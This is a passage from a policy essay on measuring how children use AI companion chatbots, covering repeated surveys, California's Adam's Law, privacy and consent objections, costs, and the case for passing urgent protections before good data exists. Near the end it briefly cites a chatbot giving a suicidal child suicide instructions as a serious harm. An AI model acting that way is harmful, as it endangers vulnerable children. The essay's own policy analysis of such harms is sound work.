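### Following the same people

Linking survey answers to chat records would show what people mean when they say they use a chatbot for support. OpenAI and MIT did this for ChatGPT users who answered a survey, and the Character.AI study used donated chats. Neither study covers children, the main subject of the new laws.

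Researchers would also need to survey the same people repeatedly, using standard measures of distress, loneliness and dependence each time. The Senate committee's analysis quotes OpenAI as saying it saw a need to investigate how bonds with its model "might manifest over longer periods of time" and calling for independent academic studies. Repeated surveys could show whether lonely teenagers turn to chatbots, whether heavy use comes before greater loneliness, or both. They could not prove that chatbots cause harm, because another event, such as a parents' divorce, might increase both chatbot use and loneliness.

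New laws make a better test possible. The main protections in California's Adam's Law, including the time limits and a default that turns off a chatbot's memory of past conversations, start on July 1, 2027. Researchers could survey teenagers in California and in states without such a law in the spring of 2027 and again a year later, then compare the changes. About one American in nine lives in California, so an ordinary national sample the size of Pew's would include only about 160 Californian teenagers, too few for this comparison. Researchers would have to recruit more, and they would need to run the first survey before the protections start because a survey in 2028 couldn't provide the baseline.

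### Objections

Better measurement could harm children by intruding on their privacy, because few records are more private than a teenager's conversations about being unhappy. Age checks add to the risk. EFF warns that people who distrust age checks may stop using a service, which would also distort the data if they moved to one that keeps no records.

Companies could report totals by age group without revealing much about any one child, as long as they left out very small groups. Studies that link chats to survey answers are riskier and should require consent from both the child and a parent. This requirement would bias the sample, since 22% of the eligible parents in Pew's survey refused even an ordinary questionnaire.

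Adam's Law is also a legal obstacle, because it lets companies use or share a child's personal information only for limited purposes, such as providing the service, protecting safety or complying with the law. Research is not one of them, so a company might refuse to give data to a university even if the family agreed. Parents can request their child's data under California's privacy law and donate it themselves, but few would go to the trouble. A narrow exception for research done with consent would be simpler.

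Companies would still draw the samples and run the classifiers, and they have an interest in low numbers. Publishing the classifiers' instructions would help outsiders spot a bad definition, but not errors in applying it. The auditors required by Adam's Law could check the counts if legislators added the counts to the audit. The researcher-access provision that legislators removed would also have helped. Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers shows that access is technically possible, but a company can end a voluntary pilot at any time.

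A survey of 7,700 teenagers costs several times as much as one of 1,000, and a small company may not have the staff to produce monthly reports. A group representing startups made a similar complaint about SB 1119, according to the Assembly analysis. However, some improvements, such as publishing questions and splitting samples, cost very little. Governments could fund one large survey every two years instead of relying on many small ones that nobody can compare. Smaller companies could report once a year, but exempting them would leave out many of the apps built for companionship.

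A shared definition could also save money. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and warns of a patchwork of rules. If each state defined companions differently and asked for user numbers, companies would have to recount the same users under each definition.

The strongest argument for acting before good measurements exist is that some harms are serious even if they are rare. A chatbot should not give a suicidal child instructions for suicide, whether 1% or 72% of teenagers use companions. In a letter quoted in the Assembly analysis, 42 state attorneys general argue that even "a single AI interaction" with a child about subjects such as grooming or suicide would be troubling. Torney's testimony calls for "decisive action by policymakers", and most of its evidence comes from safety tests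 and individual cases, which don't depend on the 72% figure.

This argument is convincing for crisis referrals and for bans on sexual conversations with children. It is weaker for a ban on all AI companions for minors, because that would affect every child who uses them, including those who benefit or are only playing. How much good or harm such a ban would do depends on how many children use companions, for what and how often. Ambrose warns against "moral panic" and prefers safeguards against documented harms, but this approach also requires good data, since a harm can go undocumented because nobody has measured it.

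Legislators could pass the urgent protections now, require comparable data from the day those protections begin, and set a date for reviewing the broader restrictions. The Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) describes the SAFE KIDS Act, a federal bill responding to children's reliance on chatbots for both emotional support and companionship. A bill like that could require surveys to count the two uses separately, so that a later Congress would know which had changed.
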